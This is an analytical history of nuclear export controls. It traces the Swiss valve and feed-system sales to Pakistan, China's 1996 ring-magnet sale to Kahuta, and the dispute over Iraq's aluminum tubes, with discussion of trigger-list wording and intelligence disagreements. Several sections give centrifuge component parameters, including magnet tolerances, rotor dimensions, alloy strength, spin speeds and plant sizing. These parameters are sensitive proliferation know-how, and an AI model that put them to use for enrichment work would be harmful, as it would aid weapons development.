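In 1979 Britain and the United States asked the Swiss government to stop VAT, a Swiss company, from selling vacuum valves to Pakistan's enrichment program. A Swiss official named von Arx replied that the government had no legal basis for doing so, according to *Page 18 from FCO 96949* (2023), a summary of a British telegram. The Swiss regulations covered gas centrifuge assemblies but not their parts, and did not mention valves. The government would try to dissuade VAT, but could do no more.

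Von Arx also complained that when the suppliers drew up the trigger list, Britain and the United States were among those that rejected a Swiss suggestion to include each component specific to nuclear weapons production. He said Switzerland could have blocked the sale with such a list, but amending the regulations now would take many months even if the suppliers agreed on new entries. His complaint was reasonable, since Britain was asking Switzerland to stop a sale that Britain's own preference for a short list had helped to leave uncontrolled. But a valve with many civil uses might not have counted as "specific" to weapons production even on the Swiss list.

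The State Department's *Paper on Activities by Swiss Firms* (1980), an unsigned note for the Swiss government, says that another Swiss company, CORA Engineering, had delivered a complete installation for feeding uranium hexafluoride into Pakistan's enrichment plant. Washington had told the Swiss in August 1979 that CORA was the program's main contractor and was supplying equipment "specially designed and prepared" for the plant. Governments with their own centrifuge programs classified some of that equipment as secret.

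The American wording is nearly the same as the treaty's, and it seems right for the feed installation. A valve maker can have customers in many industries, but hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs a system for feeding uranium hexafluoride into a plant. CORA had also supplied the installation to a particular enrichment plant, so it should have qualified as EDP under either a design test or an end-use test. The Swiss regulations did not cover it because they had translated the suppliers' "major items of equipment" as centrifuge assemblies only.

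In public, the Carter administration said that Switzerland had broken the spirit of the NPT but not its letter, according to Escher (2025) in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle of Swiss politics. This was milder than what Washington had told the Swiss privately, and it is hard to reconcile the two. If CORA's equipment was specially designed for an enrichment plant without safeguards, supplying it violated Article III.2, whether or not the list included it. Perhaps the Americans did not want to accuse a friendly government of violating a treaty. They also had other means of persuasion. American commentators noticed that Washington was taking unusual care over Swiss requests to ship used reactor fuel, and assumed that it would delay them until the Swiss changed their policy.

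The Swiss replied that they had strictly kept their international commitments, and objected to one-sided pressure from leading nuclear powers on other countries' exports. Privately, officials at the Swiss energy office regarded the American pressure as blackmail but also thought some Swiss exporters were irresponsible, according to Dodis' *Problemkreis Pakistan* (1979), an entry in a Swiss diplomatic archive.

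VAT told Swiss experts that it had made its last delivery of "specially made valves" in September 1979. The Americans believed that CORA, and possibly VAT or people connected with it, were still supplying valves in May 1980 and had signed contracts worth several million dollars. They also suspected an unidentified Swiss company of helping to provide 500 rotors that spring. Later in 1980 the Swiss government decided to review its policy. By March 1984 it had imposed a ban on equipment for Pakistani nuclear plants. The ban had no lasting effect on relations with Pakistan, according to a diplomat's report in Dodis.

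### Centrifuge parts and dual-use goods

In 1981 Britain proposed international controls on centrifuge components. It took the proposal to the Zangger Committee rather than the NSG, arguing that the Committee had more members, drew its authority from the treaty, and was less open to the charge of being a club of nuclear haves. Stewart sees signs that Britain also wanted to make Switzerland and Professor Zangger confront the problem.

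The result was the Committee's 1984 clarification on gas centrifuges, which listed parts and supporting equipment. The 1990 version of its entry for frequency changers used the frequency range Britain had adopted in November 1978. Unlike the British rule, however, the entry also required that a frequency changer be especially designed or prepared for a centrifuge plant, so an exporter in Emerson's position could still argue that its design was not specific to centrifuges. Stewart also judges the Committee's measures somewhat limited, because its mandate did not cover dual-use goods.

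Controls on dual-use items had to wait for the NSG, which met in The Hague in March 1991 after a break of nearly fourteen years. It met mainly because Iraq's hidden nuclear program had been discovered. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group that wrote the dual-use rules, insisted that suppliers had known about the problem long before and that the war with Iraq had provided the support needed for quick agreement. His group met four times in nine months. At Interlaken, Switzerland, it settled on more than 60 items, according to *Pages 262-264 from DEFE 70-2838*, a summary of a British defense paper. NSG members adopted the new regime in Warsaw in April 1992 and agreed to meet at least once a year and to tell one another about refused licenses.

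The dual-use list lets a government require a license for goods such as high-frequency inverters based on their technical properties, without showing that anyone made them for nuclear use. The catch-all controls of 2004 extend that power to unlisted goods with a suspect end use.

Swissinfo's *Swiss block sale over concern about Pakistani nuclear programme* reports that Switzerland has since refused a permit for valves meant for ventilation systems because of signs that they would support Pakistan's nuclear weapons production. Von Arx had no power to refuse a permit on such grounds in 1979.

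### Was the wording to blame?

Von Arx blamed the list, and the explanation is convincing for Switzerland, where officials wanted to stop at least some of the sales but said they lacked the legal power. The gap was more in the list and the national regulations than in the treaty phrase, which was broad enough to cover CORA's feed installation. The phrase fitted the inverters and steel tubes much less well, because a supplier could plausibly describe both as ordinary goods.

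Stewart puts more weight on the lack of a forum. Suppliers knew about the grey areas by the mid-1970s, and he thinks they would probably have used the NSG to coordinate controls on the goods Pakistan was seeking if it had kept meeting. Instead, Britain had to write to other suppliers one at a time, and the resulting controls were slow and uneven. *Pages 120-132 from FCO 177-95* summarizes a later British paper that supports this view. The paper still treats it as an open question whether the NSG should update its trigger list to reflect the Zangger Committee's changes. The NSG's list had not changed while the group was not meeting.

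Meetings alone might not have been enough, though. While the NSG was still meeting, it discussed grey areas without reaching agreement. It worked by consensus, and West Germany saw no need for tighter controls. The Soviet Union was also a member, and Britain chose not to approach it about the inverters because it feared Moscow would use the information to win favor with Pakistan. The Zangger Committee provided a forum of a kind throughout, but it took three years to act on the British proposal.

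Neither explanation accounts for Britain's delay. Britain knew in 1976 that Pakistan was interested in inverters and needed no other country's permission to amend its export order, but it did not control inverters until November 1978. Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, argues that British governments often put economic interests ahead of non-proliferation, and Dell's reluctance fits that pattern. The Swiss case also fits, if the newspaper NZZ is right. According to The Jerusalem Post, NZZ reported that Swiss and German authorities interpreted their dual-use rules very generously because most enrichment components had mainly civil uses. In the Netherlands, Van Doorne kept exporting the tubes after the ministry had warned it.

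A government that pressed hard enough could stop some goods that were on no list. By August 1981 the United States had made about 300 formal requests to other governments to block sales to Pakistan. Richard Williamson, the American official who reviewed the campaign, judged it relatively successful against the enrichment program. The National Security Archive lists centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of a rotor) from France among the goods the campaign stopped. But each request depended on intelligence about a particular order, and 1,000 of the French bellows got through.

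## China's sale of ring magnets to Pakistan in the 1990s

On 5 February 1996 the Washington Times reported that a Chinese state company had sold 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. The order cost about $70,000, or $14 a magnet. China had joined the NPT in March 1992, so Article III.2 bound it, but it belonged to neither the Zangger Committee nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). American and Chinese officials argued until May over whether China had broken a rule by selling a part that the suppliers' list did not name.

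### The order

The seller delivered the magnets in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995, according to *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan 1996), a background report for the U.S. Congress. The magnets went to the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, which had been collecting centrifuge parts abroad since the 1970s. Its enrichment plant was not under IAEA safeguards, and one press report described the magnets as a reserve supply for the plant.

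The Washington Times named the China National Nuclear Corporation as the seller. Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* identifies the seller more specifically as a subsidiary, the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation. That company handles its parent's imports and exports, according to Iran Watch's *China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC)*. This case is simpler than the European ones in one respect. Emerson and Van Doorne were ordinary manufacturers with ordinary customers, but a nuclear trading company selling to an enrichment laboratory could hardly have mistaken the buyer's business.

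American intelligence learned of the deal from an intercepted communication, according to an article for the Hoover Institution by the reporter who broke the story.

### The upper bearing and its list entry

In a centrifuge's upper bearing, a fixed ring magnet pulls on a second magnet, or on a piece of magnetic metal, in the rotor's top cap. The pull takes weight off the pivot below and keeps the top of the rotor centered without contact or friction. The fixed pipes that carry gas in and out pass through the hole in the ring.

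The trigger list's entry for these bearings covers EDP "bearing assemblies consisting of an annular magnet suspended within a housing". The housing must resist corrosion by uranium hexafluoride and contain a damping medium, which absorbs the rotor's vibrations. This is the text that the IAEA circulated in November 2025, which probably keeps the main wording of the 1990s.

The entry then describes the magnet, but the features it lists are optional, as in the entry for coolant pumps. The magnet may be a ring whose outer diameter is no more than 1.6 times its inner diameter. It may also meet one of three magnetic thresholds, such as an energy product (a standard measure of a magnet's strength) above 80 kilojoules per cubic meter. Ordinary ceramic magnets fall well short of this, but the rare-earth magnets in many headphones and small motors exceed it.

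The last condition is stricter. It requires either a magnetic axis within 0.1 millimeters of the ring's geometrical axis or a specification that calls for especially uniform material. An off-center magnetic field would pull the rotor to one side, and a rotor that turns more than 1,000 times a second can tolerate very little sideways pull. A loudspeaker company has much less reason to pay for such accuracy, so meeting this condition is stronger evidence of a magnet's purpose than its shape or strength is.

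A loose ring magnet probably falls outside the entry because it is only one part of a bearing assembly, without the housing or damping medium. The next entry, on the lower bearing, supports this reading. It states that the pivot and the cup it sits in "are often supplied separately to the damper", so the drafters had loose parts in mind there, but they wrote nothing similar about the magnet at the top of the rotor.

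The section's heading and the size of the order give some support to the opposite reading. The heading refers to "assemblies and components especially designed or prepared for use in gas centrifuges", and a magnet is a component. But if the heading alone controlled every component, most of the detail beneath it would be pointless. The drafters also acknowledge that large quantities can indicate end use, and 5,000 magnets would supply 5,000 centrifuges if each bearing used one, or 2,500 if it used two. The quantity is good evidence of what the magnets were for, but it does not make them assemblies.

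### "Not specifically on" the list

Both governments took the narrower view of the list. Mike McCurry, President Clinton's spokesman, said that the magnets were "not specifically on the nuclear suppliers trigger list" and that China had often made this point in public (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry*, 1996). Senator Larry Pressler had told his colleagues in February that an agreement with the IAEA made ring magnets a "strictly controlled" export (*Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*, 1996), but the administration did not support his claim.

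China gave two accounts of the sale that are hard to reconcile. According to Kan, Vice Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing did not deny the sale and called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* reports that Chinese officials in the negotiations would neither confirm nor deny the sale, but said any such deal would have been a routine commercial transaction. Pakistan denied buying the magnets, so it offered no civil use for them.

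Li's account does not help China much, because Article III.2 requires safeguards on exports "for peaceful purposes" to non-nuclear-weapon states, and Pakistan was one under the treaty. If the magnets were part of a nuclear cooperation program and their maker had built them for centrifuges, China should have insisted on safeguards at Kahuta.

The commercial account is stronger, since the Los Angeles Times described ring magnets as fairly low-tech items also used in stereo equipment and windshield wipers, and said that American officials tacitly accepted that Pakistan could make its own. But the same article said that the magnets in this order fitted Pakistan's centrifuge, and Robert Einhorn, the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for nonproliferation, called them "custom-built" in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Proliferation* (1997). Under a design test, a magnet custom-built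 for a centrifuge is EDP, even if it is simple and many cars contain similar magnets.

Gary Milhollin, a law professor who ran a research group on nuclear exports, drew that conclusion at the same hearing, saying that the magnets were not dual-use goods and that the sale violated Article III. He also cited Article I, under which nuclear-weapon states such as China may not "in any way" assist other countries to make nuclear weapons. Article I contains no list and no EDP test. The two articles together make a sale to Kahuta hard to justify, since Article I covers help with weapons and Article III covers peaceful exports without safeguards.

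Einhorn's phrase "custom-built" supports Milhollin, but there is little public evidence. Einhorn also told the U.S. Senate that ring magnets were "very unsophisticated kinds of devices", and he gave no dimensions or tolerances, citing classification rules. "Custom-built" could mean that a magnet was aligned to within 0.1 millimeters or just that it was an unusual size. Either magnet would probably count as "especially designed or prepared" under the treaty if the maker had worked to the specifications of Pakistan's bearing, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

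The administration made a weaker argument than Milhollin's. According to the Los Angeles Times, it agreed that the magnets were not on the list but argued that the treaty's spirit ruled out giving a state without nuclear weapons any help in building them. The Carter administration had made a similar argument about Switzerland in 1980. Relying on the treaty's "spirit" is odd, because the text of Article I comes close to banning such help explicitly. The NSG also calls its trigger list illustrative, so an item can be EDP without appearing on it.

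Milhollin pointed out that the State Department had never said the sale complied with the NPT. The department may have preferred to leave the question open. Einhorn hoped the president could soon certify that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear explosives. That certification would bring into effect a dormant 1985 agreement on nuclear trade with China. A finding that China had violated the treaty would have made certification much harder.

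### What Beijing knew

Under American sanctions law, the State Department had to decide whether the Chinese government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear program, not whether the magnets were EDP. If it had, the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, would have had to stop supporting sales to China. James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, thought this was unworkable. He valued the magnets at $50,000 and the loans at $10 billion to $20 billion.

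At the end of February 1996, Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked the bank to suspend new financing for deals in China while he sought more information. Officials disagreed about what the evidence showed. Kan reports that CIA Director John Deutch thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and that Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the trade representative's office objected that there was no solid proof. Kan notes that these agencies had an interest in promoting trade.

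On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. Its spokesman, Nicholas Burns, said there was "not a sufficient basis" to determine that sanctionable activity had occurred, according to CNN's *Sanctions averted, China says it upholds nuclear treaty* (1996). Einhorn later said the department found it credible that senior Chinese leaders had not known of the sale because the order was small, the magnets were simple, and China's export system treated them as general commercial goods.

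Einhorn first explained this decision by saying that the sale did not violate the law. When Senator Carl Levin pressed him, he corrected himself and conceded that the department had been unable to determine whether the central government had acted willfully. Milhollin thought this was too lenient on China. He argued that the seller was an arm of the state, so at least some mid-level officials knew about the sale, and that a government can act only through the people who work for it.

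Whether Beijing could plausibly claim not to have known about the sale depended largely on how Chinese rules classified the magnets. Einhorn testified that specialized nuclear equipment seemed to need central approval in China, but that dual-use goods often did not. China stated in a November 1995 policy paper that designated companies had to seek approval for each nuclear export. If Chinese rules had treated the magnets as nuclear equipment, the seller would have had to ask permission, and Beijing could not easily have claimed ignorance. Because the rules treated them as ordinary goods, the claim was plausible. Weak controls thus gave a government a better defense than strong ones. Einhorn acknowledged this problem, saying that a long failure to enforce export controls would become "a conscious act of neglect".

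At least some people in China may already have known what such magnets were for. Kan cites a newsletter's claim that China had helped Iraq build magnets to stabilize centrifuges after Iraq failed to get them from British sources. An American newspaper reported this in December 1989, five years before the first shipment to Kahuta.

### The pledge of May 1996

On 11 May 1996 China's foreign ministry stated that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities". This commitment avoids the dispute over the trigger list because it depends on the recipient. A magnet, a valve or a visiting engineer could count as assistance to Kahuta, and nobody would need to measure the magnet or learn what its maker had intended. But the commitment does not restrict sales to safeguarded facilities in a country such as Iran, which the United States suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, and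 it does not define assistance. Einhorn said in April 1997 that the two governments had held several discussions to make sure they understood it the same way.

They may not have agreed even about ring magnets. The Los Angeles Times reported that China had specifically promised not to sell them to non-nuclear states. But Kan points out that the public statement did not mention magnets, and cites reports that China had repeatedly refused American requests for broader public pledges. China told the United States that it had removed the official responsible from his post. Einhorn thought China removed him because it was embarrassed by the publicity.

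Eleven months after the pledge, Einhorn said he had no basis to conclude that China had broken it. Even Milhollin, who thought American policy toward China had failed on missiles and chemical weapons, said it was working "a little bit" on nuclear exports.

### China and the suppliers' list

The trigger list was not legally binding, but the Committee's members had promised one another to apply it. China had made no such promise in 1995, yet it cited the list as a limit on its treaty obligation to show that it had done nothing wrong.

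The treaty phrase bound China directly, and if the American description of the magnets is accurate, the sale probably breached it. China's position has some merit, because a state outside the Committee can learn how suppliers interpret the phrase only from what they publish, and it would be harsh to hold that state to an interpretation the members had not written down. But the Committee's published documents also reserve each government's right to control unlisted items, so a careful reader would not have taken the list as complete. Lack of notice is also a weak excuse for a nuclear trading company that knew its customer was an enrichment laboratory.

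The United States responded by encouraging China to join the supplier groups. In April 1997 China was considering joining the Zangger Committee and drafting nationwide regulations on nuclear and dual-use exports. It joined the Committee in October 1997 and the NSG in 2004, and it is one of the 39 governments responsible for the trigger list of November 2025. As a member, China has a vote on new entries and has agreed to apply the existing ones through its own law. But the entry on magnetic bearings still covers assemblies, so a supplier of loose ring magnets could still make the argument China made in 1996.

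## Iraq's aluminum tubes, 2000 to 2004

In June 2001 Jordan, working with the CIA, seized about 2,000 aluminum tubes that Iraq had ordered from China. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuge rotors. Centrifuge experts at the U.S. Department of Energy thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rocket casings. The tubes met every numerical specification in the suppliers' entry for rotor tubes, so whether the trigger list covered them depended on whether they were especially designed or prepared for a centrifuge. By the time the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges had become part of the argument for war.

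### The order and the seizure

Albright (2003) uses interviews with the traders to give a detailed account of the purchase in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*. David Albright ran a research institute in Washington and had worked with IAEA inspectors in the 1990s. He also took part in the dispute. In September 2002 he told a New York Times reporter that government experts disagreed with the administration about the tubes, then published a series of reports criticizing the administration's claims. In 2003 he helped the former head of Iraq's centrifuge program contact the CIA. Later official investigations support most of his technical figures, but his account of the CIA's motives relies heavily on the agency's opponents.

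In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which made and bought the country's weapons, ordered 60,000 aluminum tubes through a Baghdad trader, who passed the order to a company in Jordan. That company found an Australian dealer, who placed the order with Kam Kiu, a Chinese manufacturer, for about $15 a tube. Kam Kiu did not make tubes of the diameter Iraq wanted. The dealer sent samples 70 millimeters across, the standard size for American and Canadian rockets, but the buyers insisted on 81 millimeters.

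The specification also called for tubes 900 millimeters long, with an inner diameter of 74.4 millimeters and walls 3.3 millimeters thick. The metal was to be 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy with a particular heat treatment. The surface was to be anodized, which means coated with a thin protective layer of oxide.

Australian intelligence helped uncover the order in 2001, and the Chinese government asked Kam Kiu to stop. The dealer says managers at the plant told him the United States was ready to use force against the shipment. When the dealer asked the Jordanian company what the tubes were for, its owner said a Canadian firm would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars. A letter from the Canadian firm confirmed this. When Albright later telephoned the man who had signed it, the owner of the Jordanian company answered.

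The false letter shows how an end-use test can fail. It was the only explanation the supplier received, and it could have hidden rockets as easily as centrifuges.

After the seizure, Iraq turned to another trader and raised the order to 114,000 tubes. That trader's partners tried suppliers in Austria, France, Italy, Germany and Turkey without success. Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian company when the war began.

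### The tube under three sets of rules

In 2001 the trigger list's entry for rotor tubes covered "especially designed or prepared" cylinders made of one of several strong materials, with a wall of 12 millimeters or less and a diameter between 75 and 400 millimeters. An aluminum alloy qualified if it could reach a tensile strength of 0.46 gigapascals, and the alloy in Iraq's tube, 7075-T6, reaches about 0.57. The tube also met the limits on wall and diameter, so it was a trigger-list item if Iraqi engineers had specified it for a centrifuge rather than a rocket. In that case, China could not lawfully export it without safeguards.

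The experts also argued about the tubes' length, tolerances and surface coating, but none of these were in the entry. Kam Kiu's intentions could not show what the tubes were designed for either, because the company was filling a customer's specification and did not know the customer's purpose. A design test depended on the intentions of an engineer in Iraq whom no supplier had met.

The NSG's dual-use list also controlled any aluminum alloy capable of the same strength, in the form of a tube or solid cylinder more than 75 millimeters across. The word "capable" included metal that had not yet been heat-treated, so a buyer could not avoid the control by ordering soft tubes and hardening them later. Because the entry had no condition about purpose, a company in an NSG country would have needed a license to export Iraq's tubes whether they were for rotors or rocket casings. China had not yet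 joined the group, but American analysts believed Chinese export law also covered the tubes.

The 75-millimeter limit was a rough guide to whether a tube was useful for nuclear work. If Iraq's buyers had accepted the 70-millimeter samples, the tubes would have been too narrow to fall under either entry, even though Gernot Zippe, a pioneer of the modern centrifuge, had built working centrifuges with rotors about 58 and 70 millimeters across. The limit also covered some tubes made for rockets.

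United Nations rules for Iraq were stricter. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council placed the country under weapons inspections and import controls. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. *Nuclear*, part of the group's 2004 report, describes the tubes as dual-use items controlled under Annex 3 of the UN monitoring plan because they could serve as centrifuge rotors. Iraq could have such tubing only if it imported it through the UN, used it for permitted purposes and let inspectors monitor it, and the secret order met none of these conditions.

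Buying the tubes for rockets would still have been illegal. The IAEA's *Iraq* (2003), a report to the Security Council dated 27 January, pointed out that paragraph 24(a) of resolution 687 also banned the supply of arms components to Iraq. The leading American dissenters agreed that the tubes were illegal. *Iraq* (2002), a note from the Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence, argued that rockets were the likelier use but added that Iraq had to declare such tubes to inspectors "regardless of their end use".

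Jordan was therefore right to seize the shipment, whatever the tubes were for. Their purpose mattered because American officials wanted to use them as evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program.

### Dimensions

The CIA began its case by comparing the tube with two old centrifuge designs. The American physicist Jesse Beams developed one during the Second World War, and Zippe developed the other in the Soviet Union and later published details in the West. The rocket in the table below is the Medusa, an Italian weapon that helicopters fire at ground targets. Iraq bought more than 100,000 of them in 1985 and decided the next year to copy the design for launch from the ground. The last column gives the rotor that Iraq had tested successfully before the Gulf War. All dimensions are in millimeters.

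| | Tube Iraq sought | Medusa rocket casing | Beams rotor | Zippe rotor | Iraq's carbon-fiber rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 | 868 | About 900 | 332 | 614 |
| Outer diameter | 81 | 81 | 76.2 | 76.2 | About 148 |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 | 74.4 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 145.9 |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum | 7075-T6 aluminum | Duralumin, an older aluminum alloy | 2000-series aluminum | Carbon fiber |

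The tube resembled the Beams rotor in length and wall thickness and the Zippe rotor in inner diameter, but it matched neither overall. The resemblance to the Beams rotor also depended on which version was compared, since Albright lists another that was 1,016 millimeters long with a wall 6.4 millimeters thick. When Energy Department analysts asked which design Iraq would use, the CIA's centrifuge analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

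A Zippe rotor 81 millimeters across would have to be shorter than about 400 millimeters, because a longer one would need a bellows to pass safely through the speeds at which it bends. Iraq would therefore have had to cut each tube to make Zippe rotors. A Beams rotor could be longer, but nobody had enriched uranium in a cascade of Beams machines. Iraq had built two in the 1980s and abandoned the design before putting uranium gas into either. To make a rocket casing, an Iraqi factory only had to trim 32 millimeters from the tube and cut threads at the ends.

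The wall was a bigger problem for the centrifuge theory because it was more than three times as thick as a Zippe rotor's. This would have made the rotor much heavier and harder to suspend on its bearings. According to Albright, the CIA analyst first suggested that Iraq could use the tubes after only cutting them to length. After Energy Department experts pointed out that he had left the end caps and baffle out of the rotor's weight, he proposed that Iraq would machine the wall down to 1 millimeter. According to a CIA chart, some early Zippe rotors might have had walls up to 2.8 millimeters thick, but Zippe told the Energy Department that his had never been thicker than 1 millimeter.

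The Defense Intelligence Agency took the tubes' thick walls as evidence that they were not meant for rockets. In *Iraq* (2001), a supplement to the agency's Military Intelligence Digest, analysts called the tubes "poor choices for rocket motor bodies". They were thinking of rockets with walls about half as thick, such as the American Hydra 70, whose wall measures 1.8 millimeters. The Medusa rocket's wall was 3.3 millimeters, the same thickness Iraq had ordered.

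Iraq had declared its stock of such tubes to inspectors in 1996, and they counted more than 66,000 at the Nasser rocket factory. The Energy Department connected the new order to that stock as early as May 2001, a month after the CIA's first published assessment. But when the CIA analyst briefed the IAEA in January 2003, his table still compared the tube with the Beams and Zippe centrifuge rotors and left out the rocket. Albright reports that the analyst had the rocket's dimensions at the time. Without them, officials who saw the table would naturally have concluded that a centrifuge was the best match.

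### Tolerances

A tolerance is the amount by which a finished part may differ from the dimension on the drawing. By late 2002 the CIA argued mainly that Iraq had asked for tolerances far too tight for a rocket. MID had already called a tolerance of 0.1 millimeters on the metal's thickness too tight for a rocket. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that the tolerances were far tighter than the United States required for comparable rockets, and that they had become tighter from one batch to the next.

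American rocket engineers told Senate investigators that the tubes were more precise than a rocket needed but still "perfectly usable" for rockets. They said an inexperienced engineer would tend to demand too much precision. The Energy Department noted that several of the tolerances were two to five times looser than it would expect for an aluminum centrifuge rotor. On these figures, the tubes as delivered were not precise enough to spin as rotors.

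Albright objects that an Iraqi engineer who planned to machine most of the wall away had little reason to pay for a precise wall. This seems to me decisive against the argument from tolerances. The timing also weakens the CIA's case. The tubes seized in Jordan had rough interiors and looser tolerances than those in later orders, yet the agency had already decided that they were for centrifuges.

The Iraq Survey Group traced the tighter tolerances to a 17-member committee that the head of the Military Industrialization Commission set up in 2000 to make the rockets more accurate. Rockets of different weights fly different distances, so the committee required each casing's weight to be within 30 grams of the target, where earlier Iraqi drawings had allowed 100 or 150. The committee also changed the tolerance on the 81-millimeter outer diameter from 0.2 millimeters either way to at most 0.1 millimeters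 below, and allowed the 74.4-millimeter inner diameter to be at most 0.1 millimeters larger.

The arithmetic fits this explanation. Aluminum alloy weighs about 2.8 grams per cubic centimeter, so a casing 868 millimeters long loses roughly 31 grams if its outer diameter shrinks by 0.1 millimeters, and another 28 grams if its inner diameter grows by the same amount. The heaviest and lightest permitted casings therefore differ by about 59 grams, or about 30 grams above or below the midpoint. Meeting the committee's weight limit required the tolerances that had looked suspicious in Washington.

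The weight limit may not have been good engineering. Members of the rocket program told the Iraq Survey Group that the committee had tightened some specifications mainly to look effective. The factory then required the tube walls to be twice as even as necessary, partly because its managers feared having to pay for rejected tubes. Tight tolerances can therefore reflect pressure on the people who set them as well as the demands of the intended use.

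### Coating, strength and pressure tests

MID suggested that anodizing would protect a rotor from uranium hexafluoride, a highly reactive gas. The DOE Office of Intelligence replied that bare aluminum resists the gas, and that a coating would create new uncertainties for a centrifuge designer. Machining the wall would also remove the coating there. Anodizing was standard practice for rockets because it keeps aluminum parts from sticking as they slide past each other at launch.

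Iraq wanted the new tubes anodized so that they would survive in storage. It had bought 160,000 uncoated tubes in the late 1980s and stored them outdoors, where most of them corroded. The factory was making only about 10,000 rockets a year, so some of the new tubes would have been in storage for many years.

The CIA also thought that the alloy was stronger than a rocket needed and that Iraq would have chosen a cheaper one for rockets. But the Medusa and Hydra 70 rockets both used the same alloy, 7075-T6, and American rocket engineers said high-strength aluminum was the usual choice for cheap rockets.

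Strong aluminum can be used to make a centrifuge rotor. According to the formula for a thin tube, a rotor made of the alloy 7075-T6 should survive a surface speed of about 450 meters per second. Analysts expected a centrifuge of this kind to spin at 90,000 revolutions per minute, which gives a tube 81 millimeters across a surface speed of about 380 meters per second. The CIA ran 31 spin tests on samples of the tubes. One sample ran at 90,000 revolutions per minute for 65 minutes without visible damage. Three others deformed after testers spun them at speeds between 95,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute.

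The CIA took the tests as confirmation that the tubes were strong enough. The Energy Department disagreed, because a rotor in a working plant has to spin continuously for years. Its analysts wanted a rotor to survive 108,000 revolutions per minute, about 20 percent above its operating speed. Stress rises with the square of speed, so the rotor would have to withstand about 44 percent more stress. The tests support only the conclusion that Iraq could have made a rotor that spun for an hour. Albright, writing before these results became public, had doubted that the United States had spun a tube anywhere near centrifuge speed. He was wrong, and most of his sources were on one side of the dispute.

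Iraq also tested tubes by filling them with fluid under pressure. Internal pressure and spinning both stretch a tube's wall around its circumference, so the CIA could argue that the test imitated the stress on a rotor. The DOE Office of Intelligence considered this unlikely. Engineers normally test rotor materials by spinning them and checking their balance, whereas pressure testing is routine for rocket casings, which have to hold burning propellant. Many of Iraq's old, corroded tubes had failed pressure tests because the metal was pitted, so the factory had good reason to test new ones.

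### Quantity, price and secrecy

Centrifuges with these rotors would have been very inefficient, so Iraq would have needed an enormous plant. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, included the CIA's calculation that Iraq would need 25,000 working centrifuges to make enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons a year. The Energy Department put the requirement at more than 12,000 to 16,000 machines for one weapon a year. The estimates are close per weapon, but the agencies drew opposite conclusions. The CIA took an order for tens of thousands of tubes as a sign that Iraq was planning a plant of that size. The Energy Department doubted that Iraq could run one, since only Russia and Urenco were known to operate more than 10,000 centrifuges.

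Leaks would have required an even larger plant. A retired American enrichment expert, E. von Halle, calculated how many extra machines a cascade needs if each loses a little gas. Using his results, Albright estimates that a loss of 0.1 percent would raise the CIA's figure of 25,000 machines to roughly 43,000, and a loss of 0.2 percent to more than 65,000.

A plant with 25,000 centrifuges would also need 25,000 each of upper bearings, lower bearings and casings, and 50,000 end caps. Western intelligence agencies had found the order for tubes quite easily but detected no orders for these other parts in similar numbers. Iraq was also seeking far more tubes than such a plant would need. Each tube was long enough for two Zippe rotors, so 114,000 of them could have supplied up to 228,000 centrifuges, about nine times the CIA's figure of 25,000. A large shipment of magnets to an enrichment laboratory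 is good evidence of their end use, but a large order for tubes is weaker evidence because armies also use rocket casings in the tens of thousands.

The National Intelligence Estimate cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the tubes were for a project of national importance. Most reports gave a lower price, and Iraq had paid about as much for similar tubes in the 1980s. When an Energy Department analyst asked an American manufacturer for a quote on comparable tubes without special tolerances, the price was $19.27 a tube.

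The CIA's argument about secrecy was stronger. Iraq used front companies, routed shipments through other countries and gave suppliers a false end use. But any arms purchase was illegal for Iraq, so its buyers would have had to hide an order for rocket parts too. They also advertised for bids on an aluminum industry website and faxed exact specifications to foreign companies. The DOE Office of Intelligence judged this level of security consistent with Iraq's ordinary military and industrial purchases, and lower than it would expect for weapons of mass destruction.

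### What officials claimed

American officials made different claims about the tubes and often switched between them without saying so. The weakest claim was that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges. All the intelligence agencies and the IAEA accepted this, and an engineer could check it from the tubes' strength and dimensions. Export controls covered strong aluminum tubes because they could be used this way.

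In the National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA and most other agencies endorsed the claim that Iraq intended the tubes for centrifuges, while the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Energy Department had concluded in August 2001 that use in a centrifuge was "credible but unlikely". It disagreed only about the tubes, and its Office of Intelligence thought that other evidence showed Iraq trying to revive its nuclear weapons program. Only the State Department's bureau rejected that broader conclusion.

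Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, went further on 8 September 2002, when she told CNN that the tubes were "only suited" to nuclear weapons programs. The Medusa rocket shows this was false. Iraq had also declared rocket tubes with the same dimensions six years earlier, and the Energy Department had been pointing out the match for more than a year.

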